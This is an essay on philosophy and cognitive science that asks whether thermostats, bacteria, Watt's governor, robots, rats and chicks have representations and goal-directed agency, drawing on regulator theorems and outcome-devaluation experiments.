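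Many thermostats contain a strip of two metals that bends as it warms. When the room cools, the strip straightens and the heating comes on. Bending the strip with a finger turns the heating off even in a cold room, so the thermostat passes. *E. coli* also passes, because its level of tagging varies with the attractant around it, and mutants that lack the enzyme for removing tags tumble almost all the time.

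In rats, the best-known candidates are place cells, neurons in the hippocampus that each fire when the animal is in a particular part of its enclosure. In 2020, Nick Robinson and colleagues did the second half of the test in mice. They used light to switch on cells that normally fired near a reward in a virtual corridor, and the mice started licking for the reward in a different part of the corridor.

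By this standard, requiring a representation doesn't exclude the thermostat, so Pettit has to exclude it on other grounds, such as the simplicity of its mechanism. Error is also a problem for this standard. If a candle warms the strip in a cold room, we might say that the strip wrongly represents the room as warm, or that it correctly represents the heat at its own surface. The strip tracks both in most conditions, so we can't tell from tracking alone which one it represents. Pettit can reply that the strip tracks room temperature in normal conditions, and that candles aren't normal, but this reply depends largely on an account of what is normal.

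The American philosopher Fred Dretske defined a representation as a state whose function is to indicate something. The rings of a tree indicate its age, but that isn't their function, so they don't misrepresent the age when their number fails to match it. A fuel gauge does have the function of indicating how much petrol is in the tank, so it misrepresents the amount if it sticks at "full" as the tank empties. The gauge gets its function from the people who made it. In an animal, the function can come from learning. When a rat learns to press a lever at a tone, for example, a state that indicates the tone comes to control the pressing because it indicates the tone.

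Ruth Millikan also appeals to functions, but focuses on what uses the state. Some bacteria contain tiny magnets that line them up with the earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere the field slopes down to the north, so swimming north takes them down, away from the harmful oxygen near the surface. If someone holds a bar magnet over the water, the bacteria swim up into the oxygen. Millikan's view implies that the direction of the internal magnets represents where the oxygen-poor water is, because swimming that way helped the bacteria's ancestors only when there was less oxygen there. It also implies that this representation is false near the bar magnet, where the internal magnets point towards the oxygen.

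Dretske was less sure, because we could equally say that the state correctly represents the direction of the local field and the bacterium is unlucky. He thought the ambiguity would disappear only in a creature that could detect the same thing in several ways and learn new ways to detect it. Bennett excluded the sea creature that responds to a single chemical for a similar reason.

To test for a representation with a function, we need to know what the state is for. We then produce the state without the condition it is meant to indicate, and see whether the system does what would have been right if the condition had held. The thermostat passes, given the function its makers gave it, since the candle stops it from heating a cold room. In 1972, Robert Macnab and Daniel Koshland ran a suitable trial on *Salmonella*, a relative of *E. coli*. They suddenly raised the attractant concentration everywhere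 at once, and the cells swam smoothly for a while, as they do when heading towards food, though no direction was better than any other. Millikan can call this an error, but Dretske would probably have the same doubts as before.

Of these examples, the rat best meets this condition. In 1987 John O'Keefe and Andrew Speakman had rats use surrounding landmarks to find a goal arm in a cross-shaped maze. On some trials the rats had no landmarks. The firing of their place cells then did not consistently match the goal's actual location, but it did match the arm the rat then chose. It is natural to say that the rat was wrong about which way the maze was facing.

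However, if functions depend on history, two robots that are identical in every working part could differ in whether they represent anything, because engineers built one and the other came together by accident in a scrapyard. Someone who wants agency to depend on how a system works now will find this hard to accept.

### Several uses and constant things

In *Thought in a Hostile World* (2003), Kim Sterelny distinguishes detectors from decoupled representations by what an animal can do with them. A cockroach detects puffs of air, which often signal a predator's strike, but its detector only triggers running. A decoupled representation tracks some feature of the world without being tied to one response. Someone who knows there is a river behind the house can use that knowledge to fetch water, drown a wasps' nest or keep a toddler indoors.

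To test for a representation of the environment, researchers can let an animal acquire information before giving it a use for that information. In the classic version, published in 1930, Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik let one group of hungry rats wander through a maze for ten days without finding food. From the eleventh day there was food at the end, and by the twelfth these rats made about as few errors as rats that had found food there all along. They had evidently learned the layout before it could help them get food.

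The thermostat and *E. coli* fail Sterelny's standard. The bend in the thermostat's strip only works the switch, and the bacterium's receptors only alter how soon it tumbles. The digger wasp is a harder case. Her morning inspection affects how many caterpillars she brings hours later, so something in her stands in for a burrow she can no longer see. But as far as anyone has shown, she uses it only for provisioning, and Sterelny's standard requires a representation that isn't tied to a particular response.

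Tyler Burge sets a different condition, perceptual constancy. A worm 2 centimetres long at a distance of 20 centimetres casts the same image on the eye as a 4-centimetre worm at 40 centimetres. An animal with size constancy can tell them apart and recognise the same worm at both distances. Burge thinks this capacity separates perceiving a thing from merely registering what reaches the body's surface. To test for it, we vary the stimulation from the same thing, then vary the thing while keeping the stimulation constant.

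Davide Zoccolan and colleagues reported in 2009 that rats trained to tell two objects apart on a screen could still do so when the objects appeared at new sizes and angles. *E. coli* does nothing comparable. It detects changes in chemical concentration at its own surface, and Macnab and Koshland's experiment suggests that it can't tell whether it has swum somewhere better or the water around it has changed. An ordinary thermostat also fails this check, because it responds only to the temperature at its sensor, so a candle held nearby can switch off the heating in a cold room.

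Suppose a thermostat on a sunny wall has a light sensor, which it uses to subtract the sun's warming effect. It then tracks the air temperature even when the heat reaching its bimetallic strip changes greatly. Burge wants to distinguish genuine constancies from the mere filtering of a signal, and this case shows how hard that is without a further condition.

Constancy doesn't guarantee decoupling either. Jörg-Peter Ewert found that toads choose prey by its real size rather than the size of its image on the retina, yet a toad may use this information for little except catching prey. Burge offers constancy as a condition on perception, but he also recognises agents that perceive nothing, so he doesn't take *E. coli*'s lack of constancy to count against its being an agent.

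### The steam governor

The governor that James Watt fitted to steam engines in the 1780s counts as representing its environment under some of these standards but not others. A steam engine slows when its load increases and speeds up when the load falls, which causes problems in a cotton mill. Watt geared an upright spindle to the flywheel and hinged two arms to it, each with a heavy ball at the end. When the engine speeds up, the spindle turns faster and the balls swing outwards and upwards. A linkage from the arms then partly closes the steam valve, which slows the engine. When the engine runs too slowly, the balls drop and the valve opens.

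Let θ be the angle between the arms and the spindle, Ω the speed of the spindle, *l* the length of the arms, *g* the acceleration due to gravity and *r* a constant for friction. Then:

d²θ/d*t*² = Ω² sin θ cos θ − (*g*/*l*) sin θ − *r* dθ/d*t*

The first term on the right throws the balls outwards, the second pulls them down, and friction slows the arms. If the spindle keeps a steady speed, the arms settle where the first two terms cancel. Unless the arms are hanging straight down, this happens when cos θ = *g*/(*l*Ω²). With arms half a metre long, the angles are:

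| Spindle speed (turns a minute) | Angle at which the arms settle |
|---|---|
| 40 | 0° |
| 50 | 44° |
| 60 | 60° |
| 70 | 69° |

The angle therefore tracks the speed only above about 42 turns a minute. Below that, the arms hang straight down however slow the engine is.

In *What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?* (1995), the philosopher Tim van Gelder argued that nothing in Watt's governor represents anything. He contrasted it with an imaginary device that measures the engine's speed, compares the measurement with a target, calculates a correction and adjusts the valve. That device would pass representations from one step to the next, whereas Watt's governor has no such steps.

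Van Gelder anticipated the objection that the angle of the arms represents the engine's speed. He replied that many things correlate without one representing another, and that we should call something a representation only if doing so helps to explain the system. We can explain how the arms move with the equation alone, without referring to representations. The angle also matches the speed only when the arms have settled, and they lag behind while the engine is speeding up. Finally, the speed continuously affects the angle while the angle, through the valve, affects the speed. He thought this mutual influence was too subtle to describe as one thing standing for another.

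William Bechtel answered in 1998 that the angle of the arms does represent the speed of the flywheel. The valve can't respond to that speed directly, so Watt added the arms to convert it into a form that could move the valve. The arms therefore carry information that the valve uses. On this view, the lag is no objection, because something that can represent a speed should be able to represent it late or wrongly. The mutual influence between the arms and the flywheel doesn't seem to be an objection either. A speedometer still represents a car's speed when the driver eases off the accelerator because of its reading.

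Van Gelder and Bechtel agree about how every part of the engine works, so further observation wouldn't settle their dispute. If we prop the governor's arms up with a stick, the valve stays nearly shut and the engine runs very slowly, just as if the governor were correcting a dangerous speed. This response meets Pettit's standard for representation and, given Watt's intentions, Dretske's. It doesn't meet Sterelny's, because the arm angle has only one use, or Burge's, because the valve responds the same way whether the stick or the engine's speed raises the arms. Van Gelder and Bechtel disagree about which standard something must meet to count as a representation, and about whether calling the arm angle a representation explains anything that the mechanical description doesn't.

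Bechtel answers the second question by saying that treating the arms as representing the engine's speed explains what they are for. But the gears between the flywheel and the spindle also pass on the engine's speed in a form that the next part can use. If they represent the speed as well, most machines contain many representations, and finding one does little to help us decide whether a machine is an agent. *Predictions in the eye of the beholder* (2020) even redescribes the governor in terms of active inference, a theory on which systems act to make their predictions come true. Here the predictions seem to belong mainly to the person describing the governor.

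Van Gelder offered the governor as a better model of the mind than the computer. Alistair Isaac thinks that opponents of representation have relied too heavily on intuitions about such simple devices. He proposes the MONIAC instead, a computer that runs on water. The economist Bill Phillips built it in 1949 to model a national economy, with water in tanks and pipes standing for money. Like the governor, it changes continuously, but nobody could explain its use without saying what the water represents. So continuous feedback doesn't rule out representation, even if the governor represents little or nothing.

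### Does good control require a model?

Perhaps we could avoid arguing about individual parts by proving that anything that controls its surroundings well must contain a model of them. In *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, Conant and Ashby (1970) claimed to prove this, and inferred that the brain must learn by building models of its environment.

They call the thing doing the controlling the regulator. Let *S* be the state of the system it has to cope with, *R* its response, and *Z* the outcome, which *S* and *R* jointly determine. They count regulation as successful when the entropy of the outcome is as low as possible:

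*H*(*Z*) = −Σ *p*(*z*) log₂ *p*(*z*)

Entropy here measures how much the outcome varies, and is zero if the outcome never varies. Conant and Ashby prove that the simplest regulator that makes this entropy as low as possible always gives the same response to the same state of the system. In symbols, *R* = *h*(*S*) for some function *h*.

To see why, suppose that in cold weather a heater sometimes uses a setting that brings the room to 19°C and sometimes one that brings it to 20°C. If 40% of all outcomes are 19°C and 60% are 20°C, the entropy is 0.97 bits. If the heater uses the 20°C setting more often, so that the split becomes 30% and 70%, the entropy falls to 0.88 bits. A regulator that minimizes the entropy of outcomes therefore never mixes settings that lead to different temperatures in the same weather. It might mix settings that lead to the same temperature, but using only one of them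 would be simpler and keep the entropy just as low.

This result is much weaker than the title suggests. Conant and Ashby concede that some optimal regulators aren't models, though they call these unnecessarily complex. Entropy also doesn't depend on which outcome occurs, so a heater that always kept people at an unbearable 40°C would count as perfectly successful. "Model" means only that the response is a function of the system's state. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, point out that this function could be constant. If a cave needs the same heating all year, a heater with no sensor and one setting counts as a "model" of the weather.

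In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, John Wentworth also objects that the proof assumes the regulator has perfect knowledge of the system, and that a regulator that merely copied its input would count as a model. He replaces the theorem with a stronger one. Suppose a regulator gets some information now, must act later, and should store as little as possible. Something it learns in the meantime will determine which of many tasks it faces. To do as well as possible at every task, it has to keep whatever could matter to any of them. Wentworth proves that, with enough different tasks, the least it can store is equivalent to a full set of probabilities for the state of the system.

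Tolman and Honzik's rats were in roughly this position, since they explored the maze before there was any food in it. The thermostat never is, because it has only one task and nothing to remember for later, so Wentworth's result doesn't require it to have a model.

### The internal model principle

Engineers have a more exact result, the internal model principle, which Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham published in 1976. Suppose, for example, that a heater must keep a room at 20°C while the temperature outside swings between 0°C and 10°C every day. If the room loses heat at the same rate as in the earlier example, the heater needs 2 kilowatts at the coldest hour and 1 kilowatt at the warmest. Integral control can't hold the room at exactly 20°C, because it changes the power only while there is an error.

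If the room stays at exactly 20°C, the error stays at zero and the controller receives no signal. Yet its power must keep rising and falling. The rhythm has to come from inside, so the controller must contain something that goes through a cycle once a day, in step with the weather. If *v* is the varying part of the power and ω is 2π divided by 24 hours, then:

d²*v*/d*t*² = −ω²*v*

The swing in the outside temperature obeys the same equation, and in that sense the controller contains a model. Ordinary integral control, a simpler case, can hold a power level steady without any signal, so it models weather that never changes. By the same reasoning, *E. coli*'s tags model a constant background of attractant.

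*The Internal Model Principle: A Straightforward Explanation* sets out the assumptions behind a more abstract version of the principle. The controller and its environment must together follow fixed rules and remain in a set of desired states. While they remain in those states, the controller's next state must depend only on its present state. We must also treat two situations as different only if the controller would eventually behave differently in them. Under these conditions, each situation corresponds to exactly one state of the controller, and the two change in step.

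Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, find one of the principle's usual assumptions hard to motivate. They also show that we can interpret such a controller as holding beliefs that keep up with a changing world but never depend on what it observes, much as someone with an accurate watch can know when the tide is high without looking at the sea. Such beliefs are useful, but they are nearly the opposite of what we look for in an agent that revises its view of things, and the model still serves only one purpose.

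### Beliefs for thermostats and doorstops

Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, drop most of these assumptions. Their result covers any system that can keep itself and its environment within a set of good states, but it shows only that an observer can interpret the system as having beliefs about its environment.

A toy thermostat illustrates the interpretation. Each minute the room warms by 1°C if the heater is on and cools by 1°C if it is off. The heater switches on at 19°C, switches off at 21°C, and otherwise stays as it is. Starting at 19°C with the heater on, the room goes to 20, 21, 20 and back to 19°C, and repeats this cycle indefinitely. During the cycle, the room is at 19 or 20°C whenever the heater is on, and at 20 or 21°C whenever it is off.

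Following Virgo and colleagues, we can interpret these pairs as beliefs. While the heater is on, the thermostat "believes" that the room is at 19 or 20. When the sensor reads 21, the heater switches off and the belief becomes "20 or 21", which is consistent with the evidence. A careful reasoner willing to forget some details could have made the same update. Their proof shows that every good regulator can be interpreted this way.

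Even a doorstop can therefore be interpreted as having a belief. It has only one state, so its one belief, that everything is in some acceptable condition, never changes. Virgo and colleagues accept this interpretation but call it trivial. They place a detective, whose beliefs change with each clue, at the other extreme. They also insist that the observer chooses the system's goal and boundary, but not whether the system's workings fit the resulting interpretation.

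The toy thermostat's beliefs are less trivial than the doorstop's. But we obtained them by listing what is true when the thermostat is working, so they can be false only if something unusual happens. For example, if a window blows open and the room cools to 12°C, "19 or 20" is false. To call this a misrepresentation in Dretske's sense, we would still need to explain what gave the state the function of indicating temperature, and a goal chosen by an observer doesn't obviously do that.

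### Competence at many goals

Richens and colleagues ask what follows if a system is good at many things. They consider environments with a finite number of states, where the system can see which state it is in and can get from any state to any other. Each action leads from one state to the next with a fixed probability. The system accepts goals that are either sequences of steps, such as "reach the kitchen, then switch on the dishwasher", or choices between such sequences. The depth *n* of a goal is the number of steps in its longest sequence. For every goal up to that depth, the system's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, so δ is the largest fraction by which it may fall short.

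They prove that we can work out how the environment behaves just by giving this system goals and watching what it does. Suppose that pulling a lever releases a pellet with probability 0.7, but we don't know this. We let the system choose between two goals, getting at most *r* pellets from ten pulls or getting more than *r*. Its first action shows which goal it has chosen.

The chance of getting at most six pellets is about 35%, so when *r* is 6 a perfect system goes for more than six. The chance of getting at most seven is about 62%, so when *r* is 7 it switches to the other goal. That switch tells us that the probability of a pellet is somewhere near 0.7. Longer sequences give a sharper estimate. If *P* is the true probability of some transition, the error is at most:

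√(2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)))

With *P* at 0.7 and δ at 0.1, this is about 0.22 for goals of depth 11 and 0.07 for goals of depth 101. Repeating the procedure for every action in every state recovers a world model, which here means a set of estimates of what each action will lead to.

The proof needs only a small family of these either-or goals. Richens and colleagues also trained systems in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The systems failed completely at some goals, but the recovered models were still accurate on average, and became more accurate as the systems learned to handle deeper goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to systems that act partly at random and can't see everything around them. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves that good average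 performance is enough, and that a system that can't see everything also needs something like a memory for what it believes.

None of this applies to a narrow controller. Richens and colleagues prove that a system whose goals concern only the very next step can perform perfectly without its behaviour revealing anything about the environment's probabilities. Being good at a single long-term task isn't enough either. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) notes that policies optimal for one reward don't contain full information about their environment. We couldn't test a thermostat this way at all, because it can't accept a new goal.

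These results show that a narrow system can succeed without representations, not that it lacks them. The theorem also doesn't quite show that general systems have representations in the stronger senses. An enormous table that listed the right action for every goal and every history would meet the conditions, and we could extract a world model from it, although no entry would stand for the lever or its chances. Richens and colleagues say they have shown that the system's behavior encodes the model, not that the system uses it to plan. Still, a real brain has no room for such a table. If an animal handles many new goals with limited storage, a reusable representation of Sterelny's kind is by far the most plausible explanation.

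### Agents without representations

In *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that a robot doesn't need an internal model of the world because it can use the world itself as the model and look again when it needs to. He built robots in layers, each of which connected sensing directly to action. One layer might steer the robot away from obstacles while another made it wander.

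One of these robots, Herbert, roamed the offices at MIT collecting empty drink cans without a central plan. When it had found a can, the arm began to reach once it detected that the wheels had stopped. The hand closed when something broke a beam of light between its fingers. Each part responded to what another part had done to the world, without any messages passing between them.

Herbert is good evidence that useful, flexible-looking behaviour needs less internal machinery than most engineers had supposed. But it had states that tracked cans and guided its arm, so it had representations by Pettit's standard and perhaps by Dretske's. It lacked a stored map or a model that several of its parts could use. Looking again also works only for things a robot can currently see. Maja Matarić, who worked in Brooks's laboratory, wanted a robot that could return to places it had visited, so her robot,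 Toto, recorded the landmarks it passed and how they were connected. This record counts as a representation by Sterelny's standard because Toto could use it to reach different destinations.

Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin give a more philosophical argument in *Radicalizing Enactivism* (2013). Enactivists hold that a mind consists in an organism's active dealings with its environment. Hutto and Myin accept that states inside an animal covary with things outside it, and that evolution has directed animals at food and mates. They deny that this gives the states content, meaning something that can be true or false. A smoke alarm covaries with smoke without asserting that there is a fire, and they think that adding an evolutionary function doesn't supply content either. On their view, content arises only with shared practices like language, so a frog can be directed at flies, and snap at them intelligently,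 without representing that there is a fly.

Alex Djedovic (2020) argues in *From Life-Like to Mind-Like Explanation* that agency comes before representation. An agent has goals and a repertoire of actions, and it pursues its goals by adjusting its actions to the opportunities its surroundings offer. On this view, all living things are agents. Simple ones respond directly to those opportunities, while more complex ones face uncertainty and must sometimes take the world to be a certain way, whether or not it is. Djedovic calls this capacity more basic than representation. But a state that makes an animal act as if something were so, and that can be mistaken, already fits our definition of representation.

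Part of the disagreement about simple organisms is therefore verbal. Everyone can agree that the magnetic bacterium swims the wrong way because a magnet has turned it, and that this is bad for it. Millikan calls the bacterium's state false, while Hutto and Myin call the bacterium unsuccessful. No experiment seems likely to decide between these descriptions, because both predict the same swimming.

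The rat's behaviour is harder for Hutto and Myin to explain. When O'Keefe and Speakman's rats had no landmarks to go by, nothing in the room favoured the arm that a rat chose, so we can't explain the choice by the rat's interaction with its surroundings. We can explain it by a state of the hippocampus that would have been correct if the maze had faced another way. Hutto and Myin could still decline to call that state false, and say only that it guides the rat, sometimes badly. This would save their view about content, but it would concede nearly everything that Pettit's definition requires, because he needs a state that stands in for the surroundings and guides action, whether or not it has content in the way that a sentence does.

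## Checking that goal and representation jointly produce the action

A rat can be hungry and have hippocampal cells that register where it is, yet turn left without either its hunger or those cells' activity causing the turn. Likewise, a man who wants milk and knows that the shop is to the left of his gate may turn left only because he goes that way to work every morning. His goal and belief would together have sent him left, but they didn't cause this turn.

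Suppose a man turns left, apparently because he wants milk and believes the shop is that way. We can test this explanation by changing the goal or the belief. If he would still have turned left with plenty of milk in the fridge, his wish for milk doesn't explain the turn. His belief about the shop doesn't explain it if he would still have turned left after hearing that the shop had moved.

Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, defend a version of this test for animals that they first proposed in 1990. They argue that we should explain an animal's action by a belief and a desire only if experiments show that the two interact rationally to produce it. The action must depend on how much the animal currently values the outcome (the desire criterion) and on its knowledge that this action produces that outcome (the belief criterion). To meet the belief criterion, a rat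 must know that pressing a lever brings sugar, not just where the lever is or that there is sugar nearby.

### Making the sugar worthless

Hungry rats soon learn to press a lever for sugar pellets. Psychologists call the pressing goal-directed if the rat does it because it wants sugar and knows how to get it. They call it a habit if the pellets simply strengthened a link between the sight of the lever and the movement of pressing, so that the rat now presses without representing sugar. While the rat still likes sugar, both accounts predict that it will press.

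Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, separated the two by outcome devaluation, which makes a reward worthless after training. Their hungry rats earned one food by pressing a lever and got another food free. The experimenters then gave some rats an aversion to the earned food and the others an aversion to the free food. According to Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson (2005), in *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain*, the earned food was sucrose pellets, and an injection of lithium chloride made the rats ill after eating them. When the rats got the lever back, pressing it no longer delivered any food. Rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed less than rats with an aversion to the free food.

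The lever had to deliver no pellets in the final test because a rat that pressed and got a disgusting pellet could learn from that to stop. The free food served as a control. Rats in both groups had been ill and had developed an aversion to a food, so general queasiness can't explain the difference in pressing, and a later check found the two aversions about equally strong. The rats that pressed less had apparently combined two things they had learned separately, that pressing brings sugar and that sugar is now nasty.

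An animal could still pass the test without any belief about pressing the lever. Animals approach and handle things that they associate with food, and a lever might lose this attraction once the food disgusts them. In 1996 Dickinson and colleagues controlled for this by giving rats a single upright pole, which they could push one way for one food and the other way for another. After one food lost its value, the rats pushed less in the direction that had earned it. Both directions used the same pole, so its attraction can't explain why the rats pushed less in only one of them.

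Failing the test is harder to interpret. Heyes and Dickinson describe a researcher who trains hungry rats to work for sugar solution, makes them thirsty instead, and sees no change in how hard they work. This doesn't show that they have no desire for the solution, because rats adjust to the switch only if they have already tried the solution and the food pellets while thirsty. Until then, they haven't learned what these are worth to a thirsty rat.

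Illness can work in the same way. In several experiments by Balleine and Dickinson, rats that had been ill once after drinking sugar solution kept pressing a lever for it until they had tasted it again. Robert Rescorla found that his rats needed no second taste, and Balleine and colleagues suspected that the difference depended on how close the act was to the reward. They trained 16 thirsty rats to pull a chain and then press a lever, or the reverse, for sugar solution. Half the rats were given an injection that made them ill immediately after the session, and half were given it six hours later, too late for them to link the illness to the sugar. In an unrewarded test the next day, the rats injected immediately did less of the second act than the others but just as much of the first. In another experiment, tasting the sugar solution again reduced the first act but did not affect the second.

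Balleine and colleagues think that two processes are at work. Signals associated with the reward influence the acts right next to it, while earlier acts depend on what the animal has learned from experience about the reward's value. If they are right, the quicker response to devaluation is weaker evidence of a desire combining with a belief. It also means that a rat can pass the test on one act and fail it on another in the same half-hour, so the test is about particular acts, and we need to test several before we can say much about the animal.

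Mice, macaques and people have passed versions of this test, but as Dung notes in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, nobody knows how widespread this sort of control is among animals. Part of the difficulty is finding an action that a species can learn purely for its consequences. In 2006, Bertram Gerber and Thomas Hendel trained fruit-fly larvae to associate a smell with sugar. The larvae later crawled towards the smell when there was no sugar around them, but not when they were already on sugar as good as they had learned to expect. That looks like sensitivity to the sugar's current value. But during training the larvae got sugar whatever they did, so they could not learn that crawling produced it, and the experiment therefore doesn't test the belief criterion.

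### Rewards that come anyway

The belief criterion has its own test, contingency degradation, in which the experimenter leaves the reward as attractive as ever but breaks its connection with the act. We can measure the connection by how much more likely the reward is when the animal acts:

Δ*P* = P(reward | act) − P(reward | no act)

If a press brings water six times in ten and water never comes otherwise, Δ*P* is 0.6. If water also comes six times in ten when the rat does nothing, Δ*P* is 0, and a rat that knows this has no reason to press. Lynn Hammond reported in 1980 that thirsty rats pressed much less once water was just as likely to come without pressing.

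Unlike devaluation, this test usually keeps supplying the reward, so the rat can keep learning during it. Some free rewards will arrive while the rat is grooming or sniffing the floor, and could strengthen those habits until they replace pressing. A better design uses two acts that earn different foods, and also gives one of the foods free. In 1998 Balleine and Dickinson found that rats trained this way cut back more on the act that earned the food they also got free. Both acts compete with the same grooming and sniffing, so the rats must have learned which act earned which food.

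The two tests can also give different results. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which damage to parts of a rat's brain left it insensitive to a broken connection between its acts and their outcomes but still sensitive to devaluation. Such a rat has stopped keeping track of whether its acts make a difference, though it still acts on what it learned earlier. This seems a reason to treat the criteria as separate and test for both.

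*Discovering Agents* builds something close to the belief criterion into its definition of an agent. Roughly, an agent is a system that would behave differently if its actions had different effects. An ordinary thermostat does not qualify, because if an electrician mistakenly connected it to an air conditioner instead of a heater, it would keep cooling a cold room.

### Chicks through the looking-glass

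*An approach through the looking-glass* (Hershberger, 1986) describes a very similar case. Hershberger put hungry young chicks, one at a time, in a long narrow alley with a food cup they had learned to eat from. Photocells tracked the chick, and a motor moved the cup in the same direction and twice as far, so the chick could reach the food only by walking away from it.

Suppose the cup is *d* centimetres away and the chick walks *m* centimetres towards it. The cup moves 2*m* centimetres in the same direction, so the gap becomes *d* + 2*m* − *m*, or *d* + *m*. If the chick walks *m* centimetres away instead, the gap becomes *d* − *m*. A chick that starts 7.6 centimetres from the food can therefore reach it by walking 7.6 centimetres away from it.

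Twenty chicks faced this arrangement. For another twenty, the cup moved half as far as they did, so they could reach it by walking towards it, though they had to walk twice the initial distance. For half of each group the cup moved alone, and for the other half everything the chick could see moved with it. Each chick had ten trials a day for ten days, and Hershberger counted a trial as successful if the chick reached the food within a minute.

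| What moved | Success when the cup moved twice as far as the chick | Success when it moved half as far |
|---|---|---|
| The cup alone | 35% | 99% |
| Everything in view | 22% | 94% |

The chicks in the left-hand column mostly chased their food away. They were hungry and able to walk up to a cup, since all four groups succeeded on at least 96% of trials when Hershberger finally switched the motor off. The right-hand column shows that chicks could also cope with moving surroundings, so it was the reversal that caused the failures.

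A chick that only ever walks towards the sight of food can look a lot like Romeo in a normal yard, where walking towards a thing brings it nearer. It reaches its dish from any starting point and changes course if someone moves the dish. James's filings also reach the magnet unless someone puts a card in the way. Hershberger tested the chicks with a motor that moved the dish away when they advanced and towards them when they retreated, and most of them kept walking towards the food. If Juliet moved in the same way, we would expect Romeo to start backing away to bring her closer before his hundredth attempt.

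The comparison is a little unfair to the chicks for which only the cup moved. A piece of glitter tape marked where the chick and the cup would meet, and at some stage all but one of these chicks succeeded four times in a row from the furthest starting point, 53 centimetres away, by going to the tape first. Hershberger compares this with an ordinary detour. The chicks then got worse, turning to the cup too soon and then chasing it away. Some would walk off as if they had lost interest, pecking at the wall, and then turn suddenly and lunge.

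In the other group, Chick No. 3 did better still, failing on only 6 of its last 60 trials. It stood sideways with its head up, apparently looking above the cup, and sidestepped until the glitter tape was in front of it. Then it lowered its head and ate. If it lowered its head at the wrong moment and saw the cup, it chased the cup like the others, but soon went back to sidestepping. It may have believed that sidestepping would bring food, or it may just have acquired a routine. Only a further test, such as spoiling the food, could have distinguished these explanations.

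Colin Allen and Marc Bekoff objected that the chicks might have been acting on a belief that approaching works, since they got the food about 30% of the time, which could be enough to produce one. Heyes and Dickinson reply with the case of a pigeon that had learned to peck at a small lit patch because it signalled food. The experimenters then cancelled the food whenever the pigeon pecked. Pecking died away, so the patch reliably signalled food again, and the pigeon went back to pecking. This cycle happened twice in 40 trials. Occasional success can't have sustained a belief that pecking works, because pecking never succeeded. The pigeon resumed pecking because of the food it got when it held back.

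This answer works well for the pigeon but less well for the chicks, because Hershberger drew a different conclusion from their failure. He took it to support a theory that animals carry out their intentions by negative feedback. On this theory, the chick can choose what to approach, but its leg muscles then respond automatically to the gap between what it sees and what it intends to see. Reversing the effect of its steps turns the negative feedback into positive feedback. So Hershberger thinks the chick does have a goal and lacks only a choice of means.

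People can be in the same position. Someone riding a bicycle whose wheel turns left when the handlebars turn right falls off, even if he built the bicycle himself. He wants to stay upright and knows exactly how the handlebars work, but his balance depends on a control loop that his knowledge doesn't affect. The chicks' failure therefore shows that a belief about the effects of walking wasn't controlling their walking, but four-day-old chicks may still have beliefs or desires that control other things they do.

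Pettit's table-top robot would do no better than the chicks. If someone swapped the connections to its wheels, it would drive away from the fallen bottle, and nothing in Pettit's description suggests that it could learn to compensate. It represents where the bottle is but need not represent what its own movements cause. It therefore meets his definition of an agent but fails the stricter belief criterion.

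### Habits in rats and people

Rats that press because they want food and expect pressing to produce it may not keep pressing for that reason. In 1982 Adams compared rats that had earned 100 pellets by pressing with rats that had earned 500. After he devalued the pellets, the first group pressed less, but the second pressed about as much as rats that still liked them. The usual explanation is that a goal-directed system controls new behaviour and a habit system takes over with repetition. An observer could not have detected this change just by watching the rats press during training.

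If this is right, some of what an agent does may not be an exercise of agency. But a rat that keeps pressing a lever for spoiled food could have either a strong habit or weak goal-directed control, and we can't tell which from the devaluation test alone.

The finding has also been difficult to reproduce in people. Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues reported in 2009 that people who had practised pressing keys for snacks over three days were more likely to keep pressing for a snack they had just eaten their fill of than people who had practised for one day. In *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (2018), de Wit, Kindt and colleagues tried five times to produce habits by overtraining, using electric shocks, loud noises and snacks, and failed each time. In the last attempt, people pressed for popcorn or M&Ms an average of 2,105 times in one day's training or 11,407 times over three days.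 Both groups then ate as much as they wanted of one snack. When tested without rewards, both groups cut back on pressing for that snack by a similar amount.

Three days may be too short to form a habit, since one diary study that de Wit and colleagues cite found that a new everyday habit took 66 days on average. Or the habits may have formed, but healthy people may override them when they have time to think. Many participants in both groups kept pressing for the devalued snack, which led some later researchers to suggest that one day is already enough to form a habit on this task.

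In *The evaluation of devaluation*, Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026) cast doubt on this last suggestion. Someone who is full can still want M&Ms to take home, so the researchers replaced the snacks with money and turned one of the two outcomes from a gain into a loss. They tested 107 students. Longer training again made no difference. Far fewer people behaved as if from habit, and those who did tended to be the ones for whom the devaluation had been less effective, including some who had misunderstood the instructions. The researchers found the same pattern when they reanalysed the data from the earlier studies. So at least some of these people were still pursuing a goal, and the experimenters were wrong about what they valued.

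Breaking the connection between act and reward hasn't produced the effect either. In the first of three experiments by Molinero and colleagues, 50 students learned that responding to a shape on a screen won coins 60% of the time and that doing nothing won none. They practised four times as much with one shape as with another. In the test, doing nothing won coins 90% of the time, so responding lowered the chance of winning by 30 percentage points (Δ*P* = −0.3). For both shapes, the students went from responding in about 90% of the available seconds to a little under 40%.

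One newer method does seem to induce habits in people. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* describes a phone game that people played in everyday life. Longer training made them less sensitive to devaluation. Oddly, the most engaged players, who therefore got the most practice and rewards, were more likely to stay goal-directed. If that holds up, repetition is only part of what turns an action into a habit.

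### Stored and computed values

The contrast is clearer in learning programs, because we can see what they store. In reinforcement learning, a program tries different acts, receives numerical rewards and learns to get more reward over time. A model-free program stores a value for each act in each situation. A model-based program stores what each act leads to and what each outcome is worth, and uses these to work out an act's value when it has to choose.

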